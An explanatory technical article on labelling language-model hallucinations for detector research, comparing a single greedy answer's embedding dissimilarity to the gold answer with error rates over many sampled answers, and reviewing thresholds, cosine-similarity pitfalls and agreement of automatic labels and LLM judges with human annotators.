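# Labelling hallucinations from one greedy answer's semantic dissimilarity or from many sampled answers

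## What is being labelled, and what are the two ways of labelling it?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions fluently, but some of their answers are false. Researchers call these false answers hallucinations. The word covers errors with different causes. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) describe a model that sometimes names the right target for the drug sotorasib and sometimes a wrong one, even though only the random seed changes between attempts. They call such arbitrary errors confabulations. Other errors are stable. For example, a model that has learned a common misconception from its training text tends to repeat it on every attempt.

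A hallucination detector estimates whether a model is wrong without access to the right answer. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, list some ways an operator can use the estimate. The system may decline to answer, check the answer against an outside source, send the question to a stronger model or pass the case to a human expert.

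### Labels and scores

To build or test a hallucination detector, researchers need cases in which they know how well the model answered. To get them, they use question-answering datasets such as TriviaQA (trivia) and Natural Questions (real Google searches), which pair each question with a gold answer, the reference answer treated as correct. The researcher asks the model each question, compares its output with the gold answer, and records a label, which is a number that expresses how wrong the model was.

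The detector outputs a score, which it has to produce without the gold answer. In training, an algorithm adjusts the detector until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. In testing, the researcher compares its scores with the labels on new questions. Once the detector is in use, there are no labels to compare its scores with.

Labels and scores are easy to confuse because both can involve drawing many answers from the model. Farquhar and colleagues' detector, which needs no training, draws ten answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing and computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers spread over different meanings. A wide spread suggests an error. This process doesn't use the gold answer, so the result is a score. To test the score, they draw one more answer with very little randomness and label it by comparing it with the gold answer.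 Wang and Zhang review other detectors that convert the sampled answers into sentence embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning) and measure how similar the answers are to one another. Those detectors use many samples and embedding similarity, as some labels do, but they use no gold answer, so they also produce scores.

The usual measure of agreement between scores and labels is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen wrong case than to a randomly chosen right one, so 50% is chance and 100% is a perfect ranking. Only the order of the scores matters, so a detector whose risk estimates are all far too low can still reach 100%.

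Detectors are scored against the label, so a poor label can make a poor detector look good. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) scored the same detectors against two labels. Under one, an answer counted as wrong if it shared too few words with the gold answer. Under the other, a second language model judged whether the answer was right. On Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions, a simple detector based on perplexity (how improbable the answer's wording is under the model) had an AUROC of 85.2% with the word-overlap label and 58.4% with the judge's label. Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy fell less, from 83.6% to 72.9%, which put it ahead of perplexity.

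### From a distribution to an answer

Labelling is complicated because a model has no single answer to a question. At each step it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and a decoding rule then picks one. Jurafsky and Martin explain the standard rules in their textbook chapter *Large Language Models*. Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so the same model and prompt yield the same text each time. Random sampling draws each token in proportion to its probability, so repeated runs can produce different answers. Temperature, written τ, controls how random the draw is. The software divides the model's raw token scores by τ before turning them into probabilities. At τ = 1 the model's distribution is unchanged. Lower values favour the most likely tokens, and as τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding.

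Suppose the question is "What is the capital of Australia?" and the gold answer is Canberra. The model outputs Sydney with probability 0.45, Canberra with probability 0.40 and Melbourne with probability 0.15. The greedy answer is Sydney on every run. An answer sampled at temperature 1 is wrong with probability 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60, which is the model's hallucination risk, p, on this question.

The example treats each city as one token, so the most probable token is also the most probable answer. With longer answers, choosing the most probable token at each step may not produce the most probable answer. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that because decoding rules make locally optimal choices, a model may produce a wrong answer even though it assigns a higher probability to a right one.

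Sampling at a low temperature is also not quite the same as greedy decoding. Farquhar and colleagues sample the answer they grade at τ = 0.1. For one-token answers, that setting raises each probability to the tenth power and rescales the results to sum to 1. In the example, Sydney's probability rises to about 76%, but Canberra still has about 24% because their original probabilities were close.

Some commercial models no longer let the user choose the temperature. According to Nette's documentation page *Options and Reasoning Effort*, the newest Claude models and OpenAI's models from GPT-5.1 on reject requests that set one, and Gemini silently ignores the setting. Researchers who run a model on their own machines keep full control of decoding.

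### Is this answer wrong, or is this question risky?

A label for the Australian question could record whether a particular answer is wrong, so that Sydney is labelled wrong and Canberra right. It could instead record the model's probability of answering the question wrongly, which is 0.60 whichever answer it gives.

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) gave the two targets separate names in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to one specific answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it assigns to answering the question correctly when it samples at temperature 1, without reference to any particular answer. To get a true value for P(IK), they sampled 30 answers to each question and took the share that were correct.

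A detector that reads a finished answer needs an answer-level label. Suppose the model correctly answers "Canberra". That answer is right even if 60% of other draws would have been wrong. If the correctness check (the rule or judge that decides whether an answer is right) makes no mistake, the label is exact and further samples would add nothing to it. *CHORD* (2026) uses this kind of label: a judge model receives the question, the acceptable answers and the model's one answer, and classes that answer as correct, a hallucination or an abstention. This method still requires a definition of "wrong". *CHORD* groups abstentions with correct answers, whereas *The Illusion of Progress* counts a refusal as a hallucination.

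Other detectors act before any answer exists. Many of them are probes, small classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained probes on activations from after the model has read a problem but before it writes anything. They used the predictions to decide which of several models should receive each problem, and on the mathematics benchmark MATH they matched the best single model at up to 70% lower cost. Because there is no answer to judge at that point, the label has to be question-level and reflect how likely each model is to succeed. Lugoloobi and colleagues estimated it from 50 sampled answers per problem for their smaller models and 5 for a larger one. *Cross-lingual Calibration of Pre-Generation Success Probes for Multilingual LLM Routing* (2026)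 also uses 5 sampled answers for each combination of model, problem and language.

The exception is a system that will decode greedily. The model and the prompt then determine the answer before the first token appears, so it makes sense to predict from the question alone whether that answer will be right. Lugoloobi and colleagues also trained probes to do this. They treat the success rate over samples and the success of one greedy answer as "distinct prediction targets", and a researcher has to know which one the application needs.

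In practice, researchers have often mixed the two. Ji, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Internal States Reveal Hallucination Risk Faced With a Query*, aimed to estimate the risk that a question posed, but each of their labels described only one generated response to the question. Three automatic measures together marked that response as good or bad. A detector trained on these labels, reading only the model's internal state at the end of the question, predicted them correctly 84% of the time on average across 15 kinds of task, so such labels do carry information.

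The same mixture occurs in testing. Farquhar and colleagues' entropy score measures how widely the model's answers to a question vary, but they grade it against a single answer. On the Australian question, the answers would vary widely, so the score would be high. If the graded answer were drawn at τ = 0.1, that high score would count as right about three times in four and as a false alarm the rest of the time, even though the detector and the model stayed the same.

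### Four possible labels

Whoever makes a label must choose how many answers to draw and how to score each one. They can draw the single greedy answer or many samples. They can score each answer with a correctness check, which returns right or wrong, or by its semantic dissimilarity to the gold answer. Semantic dissimilarity is one minus the cosine similarity between the sentence embeddings of the two answers, so it grows as their meanings move apart. In the running example, let the dissimilarities be 0 for Canberra, 0.30 for Sydney and 0.35 for Melbourne. These values are invented, like the probabilities. The values for Sydney and Melbourne are fairly low because both, like Canberra, are large Australian cities.

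The two decisions give four possible labels. The table shows the value of each for the Australian question, assuming a perfect correctness check and enough samples for the averages to settle.

| | Scored by similarity to the gold answer | Scored by a correctness check |
|---|---|---|
| **One greedy answer** | Semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer: 0.30 | Greedy correctness label: 1 (wrong) |
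| **Many sampled answers** | Mean semantic dissimilarity: about 0.19 | Error rate: about 0.60 |

Only the error rate, the share of sampled answers that fail the check, matches the hallucination risk. The greedy correctness label is exact for the answer "Sydney" but overstates the risk of the question. Both numbers in the similarity column are distances, and nothing in how they are computed ties them to a probability of error.

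Of the four labels, the semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer takes the least work, since it needs only one answer and no judge. The natural alternative is the error rate, in the opposite corner of the table, which uses many answers and checks each for correctness. If the error rate does better in a direct comparison, the reason could be the extra samples or the correctness check. Separating the two effects requires comparing labels within a single row or column.

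Miftakhova and Zaytsev (2026), in *Pre-Generation Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models via Soft-Target Attention Probing*, tested labels from all four cells. They trained probes that read the question before the model answers, using five models of up to about 9 billion parameters. For the labels that need samples, they drew ten answers per question at temperature 1. Their main experiments compare the greedy correctness label with the error rate. An appendix compares the error rate with both similarity labels, and the detectors trained on the error rate were better by a wide margin.

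## How is one greedy answer scored against the gold answer?

To compute the semantic dissimilarity of the greedy answer, the researcher decodes one answer greedily, runs it and the gold answer through a sentence encoder (the network that turns each text into a vector, its embedding), and subtracts the cosine similarity of the two vectors from one. Miftakhova and Zaytsev write the label for question i as

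ŷᵢ = 1 − sim(a†, gᵢ)

where a† is the greedy answer, gᵢ is the gold answer, and sim is the cosine similarity of their embeddings under an encoder called nli-roberta-large. Their prompt supplies a paragraph and asks for a short, concise answer, so the encoder mostly compares phrases of a few words.

### Decoding the answer

The answers in the Australian example had one token each. With two tokens, greedy decoding can miss the most probable whole answer. Suppose the question is "Which US city hosted the 1904 Summer Olympics?", the gold answer is Saint Louis, and the model has these (invented) probabilities:

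| First token | Second token | Probability of the whole answer |
|---|---|---|
| New (0.50) | York (0.60) | 0.30 |
| New (0.50) | Orleans (0.40) | 0.20 |
| Saint (0.40) | Louis (0.95) | 0.38 |
| Saint (0.40) | Paul (0.05) | 0.02 |
| Chicago (0.10) | none | 0.10 |

Greedy decoding picks "New" (0.50) over "Saint" (0.40), then picks "York". Its answer, New York, has a probability of 0.30 and is wrong here. The correct answer, Saint Louis, is also the most probable whole answer, at 0.38, because nearly all of the probability of "Saint" goes to that one city, while the probability of "New" is split between two.

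Beam search comes closer to finding the most probable answer. It keeps several partial answers at each step and extends all of them. With two beams, it would keep both "New" and "Saint" in the example and end at Saint Louis. Some researchers label the beam-search answer instead of the greedy one. In *Bolster Hallucination Detection via Prompt-Guided Data Augmentation* (2025), the detectors judge the "most likely answer" from a search with five beams.

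An exact search for the most probable answer would not necessarily give a better answer to label. *From Decoding to Meta-Generation* (2024) cites work on machine translation in which the most probable output was often an empty sequence. *MAP's not dead yet* (2023) extended exact search to LLaMA models with 7 billion parameters to study such degenerate outputs. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "likelihood trap" in open-ended text, where the most probable sequence is unlike typical text. These failures are less likely in answers of two or three tokens, but the greedy answer and the most probable answer can still differ.

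Miftakhova and Zaytsev treat the greedy answer and the most probable answer as the same. They call a† the greedy-decoded answer but define it as arg maxₐ p(a | x), the whole answer with the highest probability given prompt x. The label can be computed for any single answer, but the difference affects how to interpret it. They describe an extreme case in which the model gives its highest probability to a correct answer and spreads the rest over many wrong ones, so the greedy label is "correct". That happens only if greedy decoding reaches the most probable answer, which it doesn't in the Olympic example.

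### Turning text into a vector

The encoder is *nli-roberta-large* (2021) from Sentence Transformers, an open-source library of embedding models. It follows the method Reimers and Gurevych (2019) developed in *Sentence-BERT* for BERT and RoBERTa, language models that output one vector per token.

The encoder has to pool the token vectors to get one vector for the whole text. Reimers and Gurevych tried using only the vector of a special first token, taking the largest value in each position, and averaging. They made averaging, called mean pooling, the default. But pooling alone does not make cosine similarities match human ratings well. They measured the match on seven datasets of sentence pairs, using a rank correlation on which 100 means perfect agreement. Averaged vectors from BERT without further training scored 54.8, below the 61.3 of GloVe, an older method that assigns each word one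 fixed vector.

They therefore trained the network further on natural language inference (NLI), the task of deciding how two sentences relate logically. Their two datasets, SNLI and MultiNLI, hold about a million sentence pairs. Human annotators had marked each pair as entailment (the first sentence implies the second), contradiction or neutral. For each pair, the same network with the same weights encodes both sentences and produces two vectors, u and v. A small classifier then receives u, v and the absolute difference between them, position by position:

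o = softmax(W(u, v, |u − v|))

Here W is a matrix of trainable weights, and the softmax turns its three outputs into probabilities for the three relations. Training adjusts both W and the encoder to raise the probability of the relation the annotators chose. After one pass through the data, the researchers discard the classifier and keep the encoder.

This training does not use the cosine, which is computed only afterwards to compare two finished embeddings. Whether it measures anything useful therefore has to be tested. On the STS benchmark, where people rated sentence pairs from 0 to 5 for how related they are in meaning, the large RoBERTa encoder's cosines had a rank correlation of 79.1 with the ratings. This is good evidence that the cosine tracks relatedness between sentences from captions, news and forums, but the raters did not judge whether short answers were correct, such as whether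 a two-word phrase names the right city.

The Sentence Transformers guide *NLI Models* recommends encoders of this kind for "coarse-grained similarity between sentences". Sentence Transformers has since deprecated a sister model, *nli-bert-large*, warning that its embeddings are low quality. That model outputs 1,024 numbers per text and cuts the text off after 128 tokens, which is harmless for short answers but would drop the end of a long one.

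The main reason for embedding each sentence separately was speed. BERT can also take both sentences at once and output a similarity, but finding the closest pair among 10,000 sentences that way requires about 50 million comparisons. Reimers and Gurevych report that this takes 65 hours, compared with about 5 seconds using separate embeddings. This advantage largely disappears when labelling a greedy answer against a single gold answer, because each question has only one pair to compare. The joint method was somewhat more accurate. After training on both NLI data and the STS benchmark, the large BERT model scored 88.8 when it took the sentences together and 86.1 when it embedded them separately.

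### Working out the cosine

Suppose, for the Olympic question, that the encoder gives each token a vector of only three numbers (again invented):

- "New" is (3, 0, 2) and "York" is (1, 2, 2), so their average is u = (2, 1, 2).
- "Saint" is (0, 3, 1) and "Louis" is (2, 1, 3), so their average is v = (1, 2, 2).

The cosine similarity is the dot product of the two vectors divided by the product of their lengths:

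cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The dot product is 2×1 + 1×2 + 2×2 = 8. Each vector has length √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3. The cosine is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89, and the greedy answer's semantic dissimilarity is about 0.11.

Dividing by the lengths means that only direction matters, so doubling every number in u would not change the result. A cosine lies between −1 and 1, so semantic dissimilarity ranges from 0 to 2. It is 0 when the vectors point the same way, 1 when they are perpendicular and 2 when they point in opposite directions.

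The upper half of that range is a problem for training. Miftakhova and Zaytsev train their probes on soft targets between 0 and 1, with the cross-entropy loss

L = −[ŷ log p̂ + (1 − ŷ) log(1 − p̂)]

where ŷ is the label and p̂ is the probe's output. For a label between 0 and 1, the loss is lowest when p̂ equals ŷ. If the cosine is negative, ŷ exceeds 1 and the loss has no minimum: it keeps falling without limit as p̂ approaches 1. The dissimilarity formula contains no step to prevent this. A researcher can set all values above 1 to 1, or divide every label by 2, though dividing also halves the label of every ordinary answer.

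### Using the score as a soft target

The simplest option is to use the dissimilarity itself as the training target. In the example, the target is 0.11, so the loss pushes the probe's output towards 0.11 for that question.

This label needs only one generation per question and no similarity threshold, and repeating the procedure gives the same label. It can also give partial credit. If the gold answer is "Mary Shelley", a correctness check has to mark "Shelley" as either correct or incorrect, while a dissimilarity score can place it between an exact match and "Charles Dickens".

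The researcher has to assume that an answer's distance from the gold answer reflects how wrong it is. If the detector only has to rank questions from safest to riskiest, worse answers just need to lie generally farther from the gold answer. If an operator will read its output as a probability of error, the distances also have to match the probabilities. They don't in the Olympic example, where the greedy answer is wrong and 62% of sampled answers would be wrong, yet the target is 0.11. Miftakhova and Zaytsev acknowledge that a false answer can lie close to the gold answer and a correct paraphrase far from it.

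### Cutting the score at a threshold

More often, researchers choose a threshold and count the answer as correct if its cosine similarity with the gold answer exceeds that threshold. The encoder and threshold together form a correctness check, and applying this check to the greedy answer gives a greedy correctness label. The label still takes little compute, but it no longer gives partial credit.

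*INSIDE* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used nli-roberta-large as the encoder and a threshold of 0.9 to test EigenScore. This detector draws ten answers and measures how widely the model's internal embeddings of them spread. A second check used a threshold of 0.5 on ROUGE-L, a measure of word overlap. *HIDE and Seek* (Chatterjee, Goel and Chakraborty, 2025) kept the same encoder and both thresholds to test a detector that needs only one answer.

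Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *BEACON*, lowered the threshold to 0.85 and changed the encoder to all-mpnet-base-v2. They used the resulting labels to train and test their detector on Mistral-7B's answers to seven question sets. They acknowledge that similarity can miss subtle factual errors.

New York, with a cosine of 0.89, would count as wrong at a threshold of 0.9 and as correct at 0.85. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, though, because different encoders can give the same pair of texts different cosines. Thresholds on other kinds of similarity are even less comparable. *Bolster Hallucination Detection*, for example, requires a score of 0.5 from BLEURT, a model trained to rate how well one text matches another.

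Chen and colleagues measured how much the choice of threshold matters. They kept the detectors fixed and relabelled the answers of LLaMA-7B, a model from 2023, to questions from CoQA, a dataset of conversations about a passage. The AUROCs are now mainly of historical interest as measures of the detectors, but they show how far a label can move a result:

| Detector | Threshold 0.7 | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.9 |
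|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 63.7% | 63.5% | 64.1% |
| Length-normalized entropy | 65.2% | 65.6% | 68.7% |
| Lexical similarity | 72.8% | 73.9% | 74.8% |
| EigenScore | 75.9% | 77.2% | 80.4% |

EigenScore gained 4.5 points without any change to the detector, while perplexity gained 0.4. The four detectors ranked in the same order at all three thresholds, but EigenScore's lead over lexical similarity (the average word overlap between sampled answers) grew from 3.1 points to 5.6. Results at only one threshold can therefore show the correct ranking but a misleading margin.

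Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors perform better under a more rigorous correctness measure. The figures show that detectors score higher at the stricter threshold, but not that 0.9 gives more accurate labels than 0.7. Raising the threshold reclassifies answers from correct to wrong, and some of these may be correct paraphrases. Deciding which threshold is better would require comparing the labels with human verdicts on the same answers.

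The choice of similarity measure can also favour some detectors over others. Chatterjee and colleagues tested six models on four datasets with both embedding and ROUGE-L labels. For every model, their own detector's average AUROC differed by less than 0.4 points between the two labels, while the lexical similarity detector scored 1.4 to 2.8 points higher with the ROUGE-L labels. A likely reason is that this detector and the ROUGE-L label both rely on word overlap.

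Some studies use the similarity score both with and without a threshold. Chen and colleagues report AUROC, which needs right-or-wrong labels, and the Pearson correlation between each detector's score and a continuous measure of correctness, such as the similarity without a threshold. Miftakhova and Zaytsev test the dissimilarity without a threshold in their appendix, but the correctness check in their main experiments uses one. An answer passes that check if it contains the gold answer, or if its ROUGE-L overlap exceeds 0.6 and its NLI-based semantic similarity exceeds 0.85, so their error rate depends partly on similarity.

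### Handling several gold answers

Some datasets accept more than one answer to a question, such as "Saint Louis" and "St. Louis, Missouri". Bera and colleagues count an answer as correct if its cosine similarity with at least one reference answer exceeds 0.85. They exclude cases where no meaningful comparison is possible.

The same rule carries over to the continuous label. With K gold answers g₁ to g_K, the researcher takes the smallest of the K dissimilarities:

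ŷ = 1 − max over k of sim(a†, gₖ)

Averaging the dissimilarity over the gold answers would penalize correct responses. If the model answers "Saint Louis", which is one of two accepted forms, and the two forms have a cosine similarity of 0.8 with each other, the smallest dissimilarity is 0 but the average is 0.1. The drawback of using the minimum is that adding another accepted answer can lower the label but never raise it, so when a question has many accepted forms, a wrong answer is more likely to be close to one of them.

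Miftakhova and Zaytsev define their label for questions with one gold answer and give no rule for questions with several. Anyone who applies their formula to a dataset with several gold answers per question has to choose a rule, and should report both the rule and the encoder, since both affect the label's value.

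## Does closeness to the gold answer show that an answer is right?

Closeness to the gold answer is evidence that an answer is right, but a wrong answer is also close if it differs only in the detail that matters, such as the city, the year or an added "not". A right answer can be far from the gold answer if the model uses different words or writes a full sentence where the gold answer is a single word.

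*The Illusion of Progress* includes a correct answer that is worded very differently from the gold answer and a wrong answer that is worded almost identically to it. For the question of when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, the gold answer is "1813" and the model's answer is "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." For a question about how many episodes a television season had, the gold answer is "24 episodes" and the model's answer is "23 episodes".

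ROUGE-L, the word-overlap measure, gets both of these wrong. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in both texts in the same order, allowing gaps. Its score is the harmonic mean of the share of the model's words that match and the share of the gold answer's words that match. If the gold answer is one word and an answer of n words contains it, the score is 2/(n + 1). The 12-word sentence about Austen scores 2/13, or 0.15. At the common threshold of 0.3 it counts as wrong, as does any answer of more than five words when the gold answer is one word. "23 episodes" shares one word of two with the gold answer, so it scores 0.5 and counts as right.

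These scores do not carry over to sentence embeddings, which do not count shared words. An encoder might place the sentence about Austen close to "1813" and place "23 episodes" far from "24 episodes", but this would need to be tested.

### What a cosine can measure

Any link between cosine similarity and meaning has to come from the encoder's training, because the formula itself doesn't involve meaning. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024) showed in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* how this link can fail in recommender models. These models assign a vector to each user and each item, such as a film, and predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of their vectors.

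Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their cosine is 0. If we multiply the first number in every film's vector by 3 and divide the first number in every user's vector by 3, all dot products between users and films stay the same, so the model makes the same predictions. But the films' vectors are now (3, 1) and (3, −1), and their cosine is 0.8.

Steck and colleagues prove that one common training objective does not determine this scaling, which makes the cosines between items arbitrary. In an extreme case, every pair of different items has a cosine of 0. A second common objective produces unique cosines, but they may still be a poor guide to similarity. The proof covers only linear models. Steck and colleagues expect deep networks to have similar or larger problems, but do not demonstrate this.

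In a reply titled *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, Bouhsine (2026) proves that the ambiguity disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1, and states that Sentence Transformers models are trained this way. But the NLI training that Reimers and Gurevych describe for encoders such as nli-roberta-large has no such constraint. Doubling the value at one position in every embedding and halving the matching weights in the training classifier leaves the classifier's output unchanged but can change the cosine, so the training objective alone does not determine the cosine.

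Cosine similarity tracks human ratings of how related two sentences are, but related sentences can contradict each other. According to *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025), the usual definition of semantic similarity in this research is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation.

### Testing embeddings on negation and numbers

*Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) compares two long sentences about grant funding that differ only in saying "may be available" or "may very well be available". Their embeddings from the SONAR encoder have a cosine of 0.96, and negating one of the sentences raises it to 0.98. *Neural sentence embedding models for semantic similarity estimation in the biomedical domain* (2021) reports the same pattern on a small set of sentence pairs. In every model tested, pairs that differed by a negation or an antonym had a higher average cosine than pairs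 experts had rated highly similar.

Comparisons like these mix up meaning and wording. A negated sentence keeps almost all of its words, while a paraphrase replaces many of them, so an encoder that responded only to wording would give the same results. *Revealing the Blind Spot of Sentence Encoder Evaluation by HEROS* (2023) describes a test set that addresses this problem by keeping the wording nearly constant. It takes 1,000 sentences from Reddit and changes each in six ways, for example by swapping one word for a synonym or an antonym, or by negating the sentence. However, it includes no faithful paraphrases that replace many of the words.

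In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) varied both meaning and wording by building four variants of each of 20 statements: same meaning in similar words, same meaning in different words, opposite meaning in similar words, and opposite meaning in different words. Nine encoder configurations then scored the 80 pairs of statement and variant on two tasks. The AUROC is the probability that a pair with the same meaning gets a higher cosine similarity than a pair with opposite meanings.

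- When Frias compared opposites in similar words with restatements in different words, which is how people usually write them, the AUROC was 0% in 13 of 18 combinations of encoder and task. Every opposite scored as closer than every restatement.
- With word overlap held equal, the AUROC ranged from 44% to 81.5%, depending on the encoder and task.
- All nine configurations separated similar from different wording almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 97.5% or more.

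The encoders capture meaning, some of them fairly well. The best two scored 79% to 90% at telling a reversal from a paraphrase when both shared most of their words with the original. But wording affects the cosine much more than meaning does, and a labeller who sees only the cosine cannot tell whether a difference in wording or in meaning changed it.

In a related test, Frias measured how well the cosines from a working system's similarity check separated altered instructions from faithful rewrites. For negations, the AUROC was 43% and 44% on two small sets, close to chance. For changed quantities or units, it was 16% and 7%, so the altered instruction usually scored as closer to the original than a faithful rewrite did. The check missed all 56 altered instructions, including one that changed "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" and had a cosine of 0.96.

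Frias also tested an answer grader from LlamaIndex, a software library for building applications on language models. The grader accepts an answer if its cosine similarity to the reference is at least 0.8. Depending on the encoder, it accepted between 42.5% and 85% of the wrong answers, and it accepted right ones only 2.5 to 17.5 percentage points more often. These sets are small, and Frias built them around reversals, so the rates are a poor guide to how often the grader would accept a question-answering model's errors. Short answers seldom contain a "not", but they often consist of just a name, date or number, and changed quantities were among the hardest cases.

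Retraining the encoder can help with negation. *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes extra training on negated sentences for all-mpnet-base-v2, the encoder Bera and colleagues use for their labels. The retrained encoder's cosine similarities had a rank correlation of 0.72 with human ratings on a test set built around negation. The extra training does not target wrong names or dates.

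### Supported by the gold answer, or factually correct?

Even a perfect measure of meaning would leave a problem, because an answer can be true without matching the gold answer. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, distinguish two criteria:

- **Support by the reference** (they call it reference faithfulness): an answer is a hallucination if it makes any claim that the gold answer does not support.
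- **Factual correctness:** an answer is a hallucination if it contradicts the gold answer or contains a specific, checkable claim that is false.

If the question is "What is the capital of France?" and the gold answer is "Paris", the answer "Paris" passes both criteria and "Lyon" fails both. "Paris, founded in 1887" also fails both, because the date is false. The criteria give different results for "Paris, which lies on the Seine", because the addition is true but the gold answer does not support it.

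Similarity to a gold answer is closer to a measure of support from a reference text than of factual correctness, since any added material can lower the similarity. In tasks such as summarisation, where the model must stick to a source, support may be what a researcher wants to measure. For open questions with gold answers of a word or two, the goal is usually factual correctness.

Valjakka and colleagues measured how far automatic labels depart from that goal. They drew 300 questions in roughly equal numbers from TriviaQA, HotpotQA (questions that require combining facts) and TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions). Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B each answered every question once at temperature 0.7, giving 900 answers. One annotator labelled all of them for factual correctness, consulting outside sources where the gold answer did not settle a claim. The annotator found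 401 hallucinations and 499 acceptable answers. Vague or non-committal replies counted as acceptable if they asserted nothing false.

A second annotator labelled 300 of the answers independently, and the two agreed on 90.3%. Agreement this high is less impressive than it sounds, because two people labelling at random with the same frequencies would agree about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

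κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance. The two annotators' kappa was 0.808, which serves as a rough benchmark for the automatic labels.

### How well do automatic labels match human ones?

The first comparison covers labels that need no LLM judge. ROUGE-L and METEOR compare words, and METEOR also matches synonyms. BERTScore matches each token's embedding to the most similar token in the other text. BARTScore measures the probability a language model assigns to one text given the other. The 11-billion-parameter entailment model estimates whether the gold answer implies the model's answer.

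Valjakka and colleagues chose each similarity measure's threshold on two thirds of the human-labelled answers and applied it to the remaining third. The kappa values below are ranges across the three answering models, and the error counts are totals. A false alarm is an acceptable answer labelled as a hallucination, and a miss is a hallucination labelled as acceptable.

| Label | Kappa with human labels | False alarms (of 499) | Misses (of 401) |
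|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 0.35–0.47 | 63 | 195 |
| METEOR | 0.35–0.38 | 107 | 176 |
| BERTScore | 0.32–0.49 | 146 | 123 |
| BARTScore, answer given gold | 0.26–0.34 | 156 | 162 |
| BARTScore, gold given answer | 0.32–0.45 | 88 | 180 |
| Entailment, threshold 0.5 | 0.03–0.05 | 468 | 6 |
| Entailment, best threshold | 0.22–0.40 | 187 | 120 |

None of them agrees with the human labels nearly as well as the two people agree with each other. The entailment model at its usual threshold rejected 94% of the acceptable answers, because a gold answer like "Paris" cannot imply everything in a longer reply. Choosing the threshold using the human labels raised the model's kappa to at most 0.40.

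ROUGE-L penalises long answers, but it mostly missed errors because the threshold for passing was low. The thresholds that best fitted the human labels were about 0.07 for Llama and Gemma and 0.03 for Mistral, whose answers were longer. At 0.07, an answer of up to 27 words passes if it contains a one-word gold answer, and many wrong answers also share enough words with the gold answer to pass.

At the usual threshold of 0.3, by contrast, ROUGE-L's errors are mostly correct answers flagged as wrong. *The Illusion of Progress* describes a study in which three people labelled 200 of Mistral-7B's answers to Natural Questions. ROUGE-L caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, but only 40.1% of the answers it flagged were wrong. GPT-4o-mini, used as a judge, also caught 95.7%, and 73.6% of its flags were correct. Agreement with the human labels was 0.142 for ROUGE-L and 0.723 for the judge. Both would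 probably do better on ordinary answers, because the sample deliberately included many on which ROUGE-L and the judge disagreed.

Valjakka and colleagues did not test plain cosine similarity between sentence embeddings. The closest measure in their study is BERTScore, but it compares texts token by token instead of representing each whole answer as one vector, so its results are no substitute for results on semantic dissimilarity.

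Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) tested the cosine label in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, using nli-roberta-large and thresholds of 0.4 and 0.9. Four people labelled each of 450 greedy answers from Qwen2.5-7B. An LLM judge and AlignScore, a smaller model trained to check factual consistency, agreed best with the human labels. Next came the recall version of ROUGE-L, which depends only on whether the gold answer's words appear in the response. The cosine label ranked below all three. Its agreement depended heavily on the threshold, and the best threshold changed with the dataset and the length of the answers.

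This is the most direct evidence against treating nli-roberta-large's cosine as a correctness check. However, the test made the task harder by prompting for a complete sentence when the gold answers were mostly short phrases. Miftakhova and Zaytsev ask for short answers, so this mismatch affects their comparisons less.

### What do LLM judges add?

Valjakka and colleagues also had seven language models judge the answers, each with two main prompts. The first defined a hallucination as any claim the gold answer does not support. In the second, the models were told to judge factual correctness and not to count information missing from the gold answer as an error in itself. Each pair of error counts lists false alarms first, then misses.

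| Judge | Kappa, support prompt | Errors | Kappa, correctness prompt | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02–0.31 | 381 / 4 | 0.62–0.78 | 76 / 47 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19–0.53 | 255 / 15 | 0.63–0.77 | 58 / 66 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.39–0.59 | 172 / 50 | 0.60–0.69 | 65 / 90 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69–0.74 | 84 / 43 | 0.71–0.76 | 54 / 58 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.38–0.57 | 181 / 61 | 0.50–0.62 | 51 / 136 |
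| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21–0.38 | 278 / 48 | 0.43–0.61 | 95 / 122 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23–0.37 | 216 / 108 | 0.22–0.47 | 26 / 260 |

With the correctness prompt, the four larger judges beat every similarity measure and came close to human agreement on some models' answers. With the support prompt, GPT-5.4 labelled 381 of the 499 acceptable answers as hallucinations, and its kappa on Mistral's answers was 0.02, barely above chance. Claude Opus 4.7's labels changed much less between the prompts, so a judge's general ability does not predict how it will apply a definition. A third prompt with extra rules for unusual cases did not consistently improve the results.

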